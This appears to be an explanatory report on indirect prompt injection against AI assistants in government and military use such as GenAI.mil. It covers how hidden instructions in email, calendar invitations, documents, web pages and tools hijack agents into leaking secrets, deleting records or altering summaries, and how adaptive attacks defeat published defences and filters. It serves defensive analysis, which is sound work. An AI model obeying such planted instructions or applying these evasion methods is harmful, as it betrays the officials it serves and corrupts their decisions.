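# Prompt injection against AI assistants used by governments and armed forces

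## AI assistants in government work and the threat of hidden instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that takes instructions in ordinary language. Suppose an official asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary of a long report from a contractor. Someone at the contractor has added a line, in white type on a white page, instructing any software that processes the file to leave out the section on missed deadlines. The official doesn't see the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the text and may return a fluent summary that omits the missed deadlines. The attack requires no network breach or stolen password, and the official has no reason to distrust the summary.

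How much harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the assistant can access. Since late 2025, the US Department of Defense in particular has given its assistants much more to read and has let its staff build their own assistants.

### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained to continue text. An AI assistant is a product that uses an LLM to generate answers for a user and choose actions. It may read the user's files, mail or search results. The LLM's context is all the text available to it when it produces an output, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any attached document. Many assistants use retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which automatically fetches documents or records into the context to help answer a question. A tool is a function outside the model that an assistant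 can call, such as search, email or a database. An AI agent is an assistant that can also act through tools over several steps, for instance by sending mail or changing records.

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow instructions its user or operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the assistant. For example, a visitor to an agency's public chatbot might get it to ignore the agency's rules about what it may disclose. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the assistant. They place the text in a web page, PDF or email and wait for a trusted user, meaning the authorised official or service member the assistant is supposed to work for, to have the assistant read it. The indirect form is more troubling for armed forces because an outsider who cannot log in to a military network can easily send a document to someone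 who uses it.

The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, explains in a report on generative AI in US defence and intelligence that hidden directives in data lead a model to confuse data with instructions. The institute expects this to produce nonsensical or factually wrong answers, but that description is too narrow for assistants with tools. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, told a Washington conference that anything an agent retrieves from a website or tool may enter the model's context and affect its task, so agencies cannot judge the risk from employees' questions and the assistant's answers alone. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports his remarks.

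People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking and the poisoning of training data. In jailbreaking, the user words a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules, for example by helping with a weapon. This overlaps with direct injection, where the user also types the attack, but in indirect injection the user is the victim. In training data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the text used to train a model, and the effect persists for every user until someone retrains or replaces the model. Prompt injection doesn't change the model and works only while the hostile text is in the context. Some writers also use "poisoning" to describe slipping a document into a library that an assistant searches. If that document carries instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection in the sense used here.

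### GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, which a 2025 executive order rebranded the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 as a portal where service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial LLMs for unclassified work. Its first product was Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Officials had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but the plan fell through when the company insisted on contract terms against its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons.

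The risk of injection depends on how much outside text these products take in. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that users can upload files, have the system retrieve passages from their own documents, run "deep research" functions and keep persistent chat histories. According to the Department of War announcement, ChatGPT Mil centres on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant that a user sets up for a recurring job. Grok for Government adds persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". In June 2026 the Department of War (2026) began moving the data from GAMECHANGER, its search engine for internal policy, into the portal.

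Web search is another possible route for hidden instructions. The Department of War's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), presented a link to Google Search as a way to make answers reliable and reduce invented ones. The link may do that, but it also exposes the model to pages written by strangers. Nine days after the launch, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) quoted a defence official who said that the Gemini product appeared to use a stored, probably curated, copy of web content unless the user switched this off. The official, who was worried about accuracy rather than hidden instructions, said the average user would not know to look for the setting, which is a problem in both cases. A Google representative referred the reporter to a document on how the company curates its index and did not answer specific questions. The release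 had promised free training, but sources told DefenseScoop that they had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data.

The work is mostly paperwork. Early users mentioned award packages, emails, memoranda, performance reviews and orders. In an interview for Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested reconciling supply and maintenance updates. Both OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. Paperwork is still a serious target because it includes orders, supply records and reports to Congress.

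### How many people use it

Published counts of GenAI.mil users differ. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave a figure of 1.2 million in April 2026. In May, CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months. In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, claimed that one and a half million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That claim conflicts with later figures from James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, who said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

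Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from a top Pentagon official. A service cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had, so either one figure is out of date or the two officials were counting different things. Mazol's figure is more likely to be out of date, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already given 1.7 million at the start of July. Perhaps two million people have tried the portal, and half a million is the better guide to how many rely on it.

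Officials also say that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before. That is hard to reconcile with the use of NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory ran from June 2024 to December 2025, while the Army had its own, CamoGPT. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that NIPRGPT had 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 by the time it closed. Use has grown since then, but from a much higher base than the officials' comparison implies. NIPRGPT's history also shows that security officers could disagree about such tools, since the Army blocked it from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns.

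Custom agents have multiplied even faster than users. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them about two weeks after the Pentagon's digital and AI office began releasing agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). In July Edwards still gave "more than 100,000", while the department, in its notice about GAMECHANGER, gave a figure of hundreds of thousands within six months. None of these counts shows what the agents can do. Many may be chatbots with saved instructions, which would make them assistants rather than agents in the stricter sense above. The danger from a hidden instruction is quite different if the software can only answer questions.

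Some government AI assistants do more than fill in forms. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said one agent cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and another cut the time to produce a spot report for the White House's World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures are his own, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The same article describes a more contained design, the Army chatbot Staff Sgt. Star, which answers recruiters' questions from a curated store of approved procedures. An outsider would find it much harder to insert text into that store than to put it on a web page.

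### Civilian agencies, states and other countries

Civilian agencies are moving in the same direction, some more cautiously than others. At the Washington conference where Fernandez spoke, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. He also doubted that agencies had enough staff to keep a person involved at every step, but an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop.

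In the 2025 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, 82% of state technology chiefs reported that their employees used generative AI at work. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a white paper for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, rates prompt injection as "likely an increasing threat" to them, partly because they have adopted generative AI so widely. At the end of 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Such assistants routinely process email and shared documents, much of which outsiders write.

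### What an Impact Level certifies

Pentagon announcements about these tools often refer to controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified US government information that law or policy requires agencies to protect, such as certain personnel and procurement records. They also refer to Impact Levels (ILs), the Pentagon's grades for cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 covers CUI and IL6 covers Secret information. All three products on GenAI.mil are accredited at IL5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Edwards mentions offerings at IL6 and IL7, but in September Mazol spoke of bringing frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks as a future step for the department.

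Accrediting OpenAI's version took from February to the end of August 2026. A defence official told Nextgov that controlled unclassified information cannot go into a commercial model, so the builders engineer a separate environment for it. A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The builders have to find computing capacity, keep track of users and their individual security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

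The IL5 grade therefore certifies who may access the hosting environment, where its data is stored and how well it resists intruders. A document containing injected instructions can get in without any intrusion, because an authorised user uploads it or the assistant fetches it while doing its job. It is then inside the accredited environment along with the CUI. Nothing in the public descriptions of IL5 suggests that the grade certifies how a model behaves when a file contains instructions. The NSA's search for weaknesses may well include such files, but the officials who described it did not say so, and none of the three launch releases mentions prompt injection. The first release says that certification for CUI and IL5 makes the tools "secure for operational use", which is a broader claim than a grade for data hosting can support.

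### The officers' warning

A month before GenAI.mil opened, Defense News published an article about this gap, *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos*. The blog Missile Defense Briefing reposted it on 13 November 2025, and the full text is also on the Marine Corps Times website. The current and former officers cited in the article expect adversaries to use injected instructions to steal files, distort public opinion or otherwise turn chatbots against trusted users. According to the article, this is possible because LLMs cannot distinguish malicious instructions from those of the trusted user.

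Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israel Defense Forces' cyberwarfare unit, compared an injected assistant to "a spy in your ranks" and said it could delete records and bias decisions. He co-founded Legit Security, which had recently found a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Nicolas Chaillan, formerly chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, founded Ask Sage, which sells the Army a product that limits what data an AI model can reach. He said that China was using offensive AI "like nobody else" and that Ask Sage had stopped every attack against it. The article includes no independent confirmation of the second claim.

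The serving members whom Defense News quoted said less about injection than the opening suggests. Andre Slonopas of the Virginia Army National Guard, who uses Ask Sage and has no stated stake in it, described a September 2025 exercise in which an AI attacker "absolutely defeated" a team of human defenders who could watch its unencrypted traffic. Because the AI system was breaking into networks, the exercise is evidence about the speed of automated attacks, but offers little evidence about whether a hidden line in a PDF can make an official's assistant follow an attacker's instructions. An anonymous military official discussed China's skill and how AI helps attackers pose as one another. Army Cyber Command did not comment, citing the lapse in government funding.

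The forecast in the Defense News article also goes further than its evidence. State-backed hackers had already used Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot to write malware and create fake personas, and former officials concluded from this that an injection ordering the bots to copy files or spread lies was near. Subverting someone else's chatbot takes different skills from using one as a tool, though hackers who use chatbots have an obvious interest in subverting them. The article did not report an injection against a military assistant.

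Better support comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to play the problem down. A researcher had shown that commands hidden in a Google Docs file could make the company's new browser, ChatGPT Atlas, replace the analysis a user had asked for. Responding to public criticism of the browser, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and said he expected adversaries to put significant time and resources into exploiting it. Microsoft told Defense News that its staff continuously try to hack Copilot, that it blocks users who exploit the holes they find, and that its systems "remain resilient". Ten months later the Pentagon put a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

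## Why a model follows instructions in what it reads, and how often

### One sequence of tokens

OpenAI can't simply fix the vulnerability that Stuckey described, because it comes from the way an LLM takes in text. When the official in the earlier example asks for a summary of the contractor's report, the assistant's software assembles the model's input. It starts with the operator's standing instructions, then adds the official's request and the text of the report, including the hidden line. It separates these parts with special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn. A program called a tokeniser then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number, so the model receives everything as one long sequence of numbers.

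From that row the model computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, write the model as a function:

$$M_\Theta : V^* \to P(V)$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $V^*$ is the set of all sequences of tokens from it, $P(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the next token, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers learned during training. The function takes a single input, with no separate slot for material that the model should read but not obey. If the assistant has tools, a command to send an email is also a sequence of tokens that the model produces and the surrounding software recognises and carries out.

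The markers between the parts are tokens too, and they affect the output only as far as training has made them do so. A model that ignores every instruction after the marker for fetched text is possible in principle, and training can push the parameters towards it. But nobody can yet inspect the parameters to confirm that training has produced such a model, and testers keep finding strings that models still follow. The markers therefore make the model less likely to act on the hidden line, but it still can.

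The boundary is also hard to define exactly. The official wants the report to influence the summary. If the report tells readers to use the revised figures in an annex, the summary should reflect that, but it should not change because a sentence in the same report tells software to leave out the missed deadlines.

Pandya and colleagues also give a formal statement of the attack. Call the user's trusted request $x_{Trusted}$, the adversary's string $x_{Adv}$ and the output the adversary wants $y_{Target}$. The adversary looks for an $x_{Adv}$ such that

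$$LLM_\Theta(\mathrm{Combine}(x_{Trusted}, x_{Adv})) \approx y_{Target}$$

$LLM_\Theta$ is the text the model generates by repeating the next-token step. Combine is everything the software does to assemble the input, including any filtering and marking. The attacker's target may be a false sentence in a summary or a call to the email tool, and an approximate match is usually enough.

The adversary controls only $x_{Adv}$. The defender can change Combine, by marking or filtering the text, or change $\Theta$, by training the model further. After either change, the adversary still has to search for a string that works. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{125}$ possible 25-token strings to try.

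### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection often seems familiar to security staff at first because it resembles SQL injection, in which a system also treats somebody's data as an instruction. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can make the database return or delete its records.

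Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The program sends the database engine a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. Because of how the engine works, it never interprets that text as part of the command, so programmers don't need to guess what attackers might write.

The resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads people, according to David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). His December 2025 post for the NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a database engine handles commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that distinction. Inside an LLM, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer instructions over data, or highlight the data for it, but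 the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The contractor can't open the official's mail and files, but the official's assistant can, and the hidden line may get it to do so for him. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is behind each request. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because he sees no equivalent repair when the model's only input is tokens, some of them written by the attacker. He therefore wants organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, mostly through limits built around the model, and to consider not using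 an LLM where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The argument concerns LLMs as companies build them now. It might not apply to a future design with a separate channel for untrusted text, and he says only "may never". Still, OpenAI took a similar view in December 2025, when it conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

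### Protections applied to the model

Developers have reduced the problem considerably by training models to rank instructions by source, marking fetched text as data, and screening inputs for attacks before the model reads them. How well these protections appear to work depends heavily on how they are tested. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and revises the attack until it gets through, as a foreign intelligence service presumably would.

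In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against jailbreaking and others against prompt injection. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated search, an attacking model that learned from its failures, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

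StruQ and SecAlign, two academic systems, train a model to rank instructions by source. Both use reserved tokens to separate instructions from data, and strip those tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ trains the model on clean examples, which show it following legitimate instructions, and on contaminated ones, which show it ignoring instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the response to a trusted instruction over the response to an untrusted one. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" uses the same principle, though its details are not public.

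Hand-written attacks almost never worked against StruQ or SecAlign. SecAlign also withstood nearly all the attacks from a standard optimisation program, which still broke StruQ about 60% of the time. Pandya and colleagues wrote an attack that exploited the internal structure of the models. It succeeded in 75% of the test cases on one model with SecAlign and 57% on another. It used up to 25 tokens of added text, whereas the original tests had allowed 20. They tested the worst case, in which the attacker has a full copy of the model and knows everything else in its context. An outsider has no such copy of Gemini or ChatGPT, but anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published.

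Nasr and colleagues got a similar result for Meta SecAlign, a later version for agents, without using the model's internals. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and their adaptive search 96%. They compare this with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed but generating new attacks against the model during training helped. OpenAI now appears to be doing something similar. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained through self-play, that the company uses to find weaknesses and fix them before release. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack.

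Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers developed, marks parts of the input and tells the model how to treat them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched text. Both take little work to add because they leave the model unchanged. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each.

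A filter is usually a second, smaller model that classifies incoming text as safe or unsafe. Nasr and colleagues tested four. Their search for attack texts beat Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71%. The search received each filter's classification and confidence score after every try, which a real attacker might not. Many of the texts that got through looked harmless and did not openly try to override the user, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of ordinary office mail. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases because an attacker can always reword. Nasr and colleagues still recommend keeping detectors as one layer among several, because they stop crude attacks with little overhead.

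A cleverer kind of check relies on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise the fetched material. If both runs produce the same tool call, the fetched text probably caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request. Nasr and colleagues' search got past MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of the scheme, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

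*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. It tested eight defences on agents built on two models, using 100 test cases. With no defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the weaker agent and 9% on the stronger. The best defence cut the weaker agent's rate to 12%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded at least 50% of the time on both agents, whichever defence was used, so the stronger agent did far worse than it had against ordinary attacks with no defence. One filter caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% or 10% of the adapted ones, depending on the agent. The models were small and are now old, and the attacker had full access to them, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products, but the gap between ordinary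 and adapted attacks has persisted since.

### Measured success rates

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". In late 2025 it worked on a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI companies and Gray Swan, a firm that runs contests in attacking AI models. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the rates are out of date, but later tests build on the competition's design.

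*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to attack 13 models over three weeks. Each participant controlled part of one email, file or web page in a scenario prepared by the organisers, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent that was checking for urgent mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to show no sign of the attack, since a user usually sees only that answer.

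Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed in at least one scenario; Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 and Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have been chance. The developer's training seemed to matter more than capability.

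Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Those advantages do raise the rates, but the denominator includes every failed experiment by every participant, skilled or not, which lowers them. When the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. On another Gray Swan benchmark, which used "very strong" attacks, the rate was 4.7% for a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. All three rates may be correct, even though the highest is about nine times the lowest, because an attack success rate depends on the set of attacks as well as the model.

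The organisers have since repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from an early round for its July 2026 system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 5. It chose attacks that worked across several models. The table below gives Anthropic's results and some from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported later. A dash means the source gives no figure.

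| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open-weight) | – | 94.3% | iAfrica |

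Anthropic benefits from a table that ranks its own model first, but the tracker gives the low figures some support. It ranks Google's two models first and Anthropic's close behind, so the best developers seem to have been able to reach about 2% within 15 attempts in late 2026. Gray Swan works with the companies it ranks, though it told reporters that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Rates vary widely between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agency that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers to keep its data in-house may be choosing a model that is far easier to hijack.

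Attack success rates also vary with the assistant's task. For coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practised on earlier models, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, and at least once in 13 scenarios. A filter that inspects incoming material reduced this to 0.18% and four scenarios. For web browsing, professional attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and the rate was 3.7% without safeguards. A model's rate in one setting can be a poor guide to its rate in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in browsing.

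When Anthropic turned on its strongest browser safeguards, which combine the filter with a check on outgoing actions, none of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's headline suggested that the problem in browsers might be solved. The result is impressive, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and when the card appeared the company was still setting up the public contest in which strangers could attack the model directly.

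Much of the public record concerns Claude because Anthropic publishes more detail. Its card for Opus 4.8 broke the results down by setting, and VentureBeat says other companies' cards do not. The figures for OpenAI's newer models are second-hand. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, says the company reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection and 99.99% to direct injection. If that is right, roughly 3 in 100 indirect attacks in OpenAI's test got through, but this figure is hard to use without knowing how strong the attacks were.

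Academic tests give higher averages because they include weaker models. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several developers and used two methods to judge whether each attack had compromised the agent. Another LLM counted 19.6% of runs as compromised, while a fixed automatic check counted 15.4% of the same runs. Using the LLM as judge therefore made the measured rate about a quarter higher.

These results don't show how often prompt injection would succeed against GenAI.mil, because the tests used public versions of the models. The government editions have their own standing instructions, tools and perhaps filters. The Pentagon also left out Claude, the model with the fullest test record. Google's results have improved. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, attacks that had worked elsewhere succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 4 now leads the tracker.

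### The arithmetic of repetition

A rate of a fraction of one percent sounds safe until the attempts add up. Suppose that each hostile item has the same probability $p$ of succeeding and that the items are independent, so that the fate of one tells you nothing about the next. All $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success with 693 items, and about a 99.3% chance with 5,000. On average, five of those 5,000 succeed.

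In the formula, $n$ counts only hostile inputs. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low rate is a real risk where agents process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most of those inputs are harmless. 5,000 hostile items would be a great many for a single official, but at the Pentagon, where about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day, that is one for every hundred of them.

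The formula also shows why a test with no successful attacks can't rule out a low success rate. If attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, an assistant would still withstand 1,290 independent attempts about 27% of the time. Anthropic's zero in the browser test is therefore compatible with a rate that would make a breach almost certain over 5,000 hostile items. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 1,290 attempts rules out only rates above about 0.23%.

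Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. If they were, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt on Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, by which point independent attempts would make at least one success practically certain. The clearest case is Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on the same kind of task, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, they would have occurred in around nine.

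One reason is that $p$ varies from situation to situation. If half of all situations have a rate of 0.2% and the other half are immune, the average is 0.1%. But an attacker who sends 5,000 items into one situation, chosen at random, has about a 50% chance of success instead of the 99.3% the formula gives, because half the time no number of attempts will help. The formula overstates the danger when many attempts target the same assistant doing the same task, and is more accurate when they are spread across many assistants and tasks.

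Attempts that share wording also tend to succeed or fail together. In the 2025 competition, one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that collectively worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Suppose an attacker sends one such text to 5,000 officials whose assistants all run on the same model. In the extreme case, the text works on all of them or none. The chance of any success is then only 0.1%, but a success compromises 5,000 assistants, so the average number compromised is still five. Real results would vary more, because models choose their words partly at random and an attack that worked once often fails when repeated. But buying one model for a whole department moves the risk toward that extreme.

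An attacker who can see failures improves the next attempt, so $p$ rises. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection, and David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the text right. That advice works only if the attacker practises on the target. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the rerun, so an attacker can do much of the practising on a commercial model bought under another name, and the department's logs will contain only the finished text.

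## How hostile text reaches an official's assistant

An attacker who has perfected an injection on a commercial model still has to get it into the context of an official's assistant. The possible routes differ in who can plant text there, what makes the assistant read it, and whether the user sees it. Researchers have attacked real products through some of these routes. For others, the evidence is a warning from security agencies or an inference from how assistants work.

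### Email and calendar invitations

Anyone who knows an official's email address can send them hostile text. It enters the assistant's context when the official asks for a summary of new mail, often to avoid reading it. Google tested this route on its own models and described the tests in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The attacker emailed the user, the user asked for a summary, and the attack succeeded if Gemini sent the user's secrets to the attacker's address.

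Hostile text can also reach an assistant through a calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked their own accounts on the Gemini assistants available to the public in early 2025. They put instructions in the titles of meeting invitations. When the user asked about the week's events, Gemini fetched the titles with the rest of the calendar. In one demonstration, it deleted a meeting. In others, it acted only after the user thanked it, so the harmful action didn't directly follow the request that had let the text in. The titles are visible in the calendar, but a user who has asked an assistant to read out the day's meetings may not look there.

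Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and even the known-senders setting would let in invitations from a contractor who writes every week. Google has since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and filters for injected text, so these particular attacks may no longer work. Government mail systems have their own settings and filters, but it is a fairly safe inference that the route exists there too.

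### Documents with hidden text

Anyone who can send or share a file can put hostile text in it, and the assistant reads the file when a user uploads it or when retrieval finds it in a shared folder. The user sees a rendered page, but the model receives the text that a parser program extracts from the file, which can differ from the text on the page. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists white text, PDF metadata, hidden comment fields and deceptive Unicode characters as places where an applicant could put instructions. PCQuest describes research that found the same gap between the page and the extracted text when AI reviews scientific papers.

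*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) is the published test closest to government paperwork. It tested five models on made-up industrial documents and six kinds of task, one of which was to extract compliance data from vendors' replies to a request for quotes. Of 3,000 injection attempts, 65.1% succeeded, and the rate for the vendor task was 62.8%. Instructions inside the source document, the relevant case for an outsider, worked 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for instructions added to the end of the prompt.

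These averages combine very different results from different models. The three small open-weight models followed more than 83% of the injections, GPT-4o 55.8% and a recent Claude Sonnet model 10.7%. Nearly all of Claude's failures came from injections that tried to replace a true fact with a false one. These worked 45% of the time, and Watson and colleagues suggest that they pass for ordinary corrections. Attempts to override Claude's task, suppress information, break the output format or leak data worked at most 5% of the time.

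A vendor can lie in a bid without injection, but the hidden correction makes the lie look like the assistant's mistake if anyone notices it. An evaluator who opens the file finds the true figure, while the assistant's comparison table contains the false one.

### Web pages and links

A website's owner, or anyone who can post a comment on the site, can put hostile text on a web page. The assistant reads the page when it searches the web for an answer. The user sees the answer and perhaps some links, but not the text the assistant fetched. Anthropic's browser tests are direct evidence that models sometimes obey hostile text on web pages.

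*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, points out that an agent that searches repeatedly is at more risk than an assistant that searches once, because each step may bring in another hostile page. The "deep research" functions on GenAI.mil probably search repeatedly. If Gemini on GenAI.mil reads a curated copy of the web, an attacker would first have to get a page into that copy.

A less obvious route for hostile text is a web link that fills in a prompt for the user, which most major assistants accept. Microsoft (2026) found dozens of companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. A careful user could spot the instruction by hovering over the button. The assistant receives the text as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust fetched material gives little protection.

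### Tools, skills and other agents

When an agent calls a tool, the tool's reply goes into the agent's context, and users rarely see the raw reply. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular kind of job. People who can insert hostile text this way include the developer of the tool or skill, anyone who has broken into it, and anyone whose data it returns.

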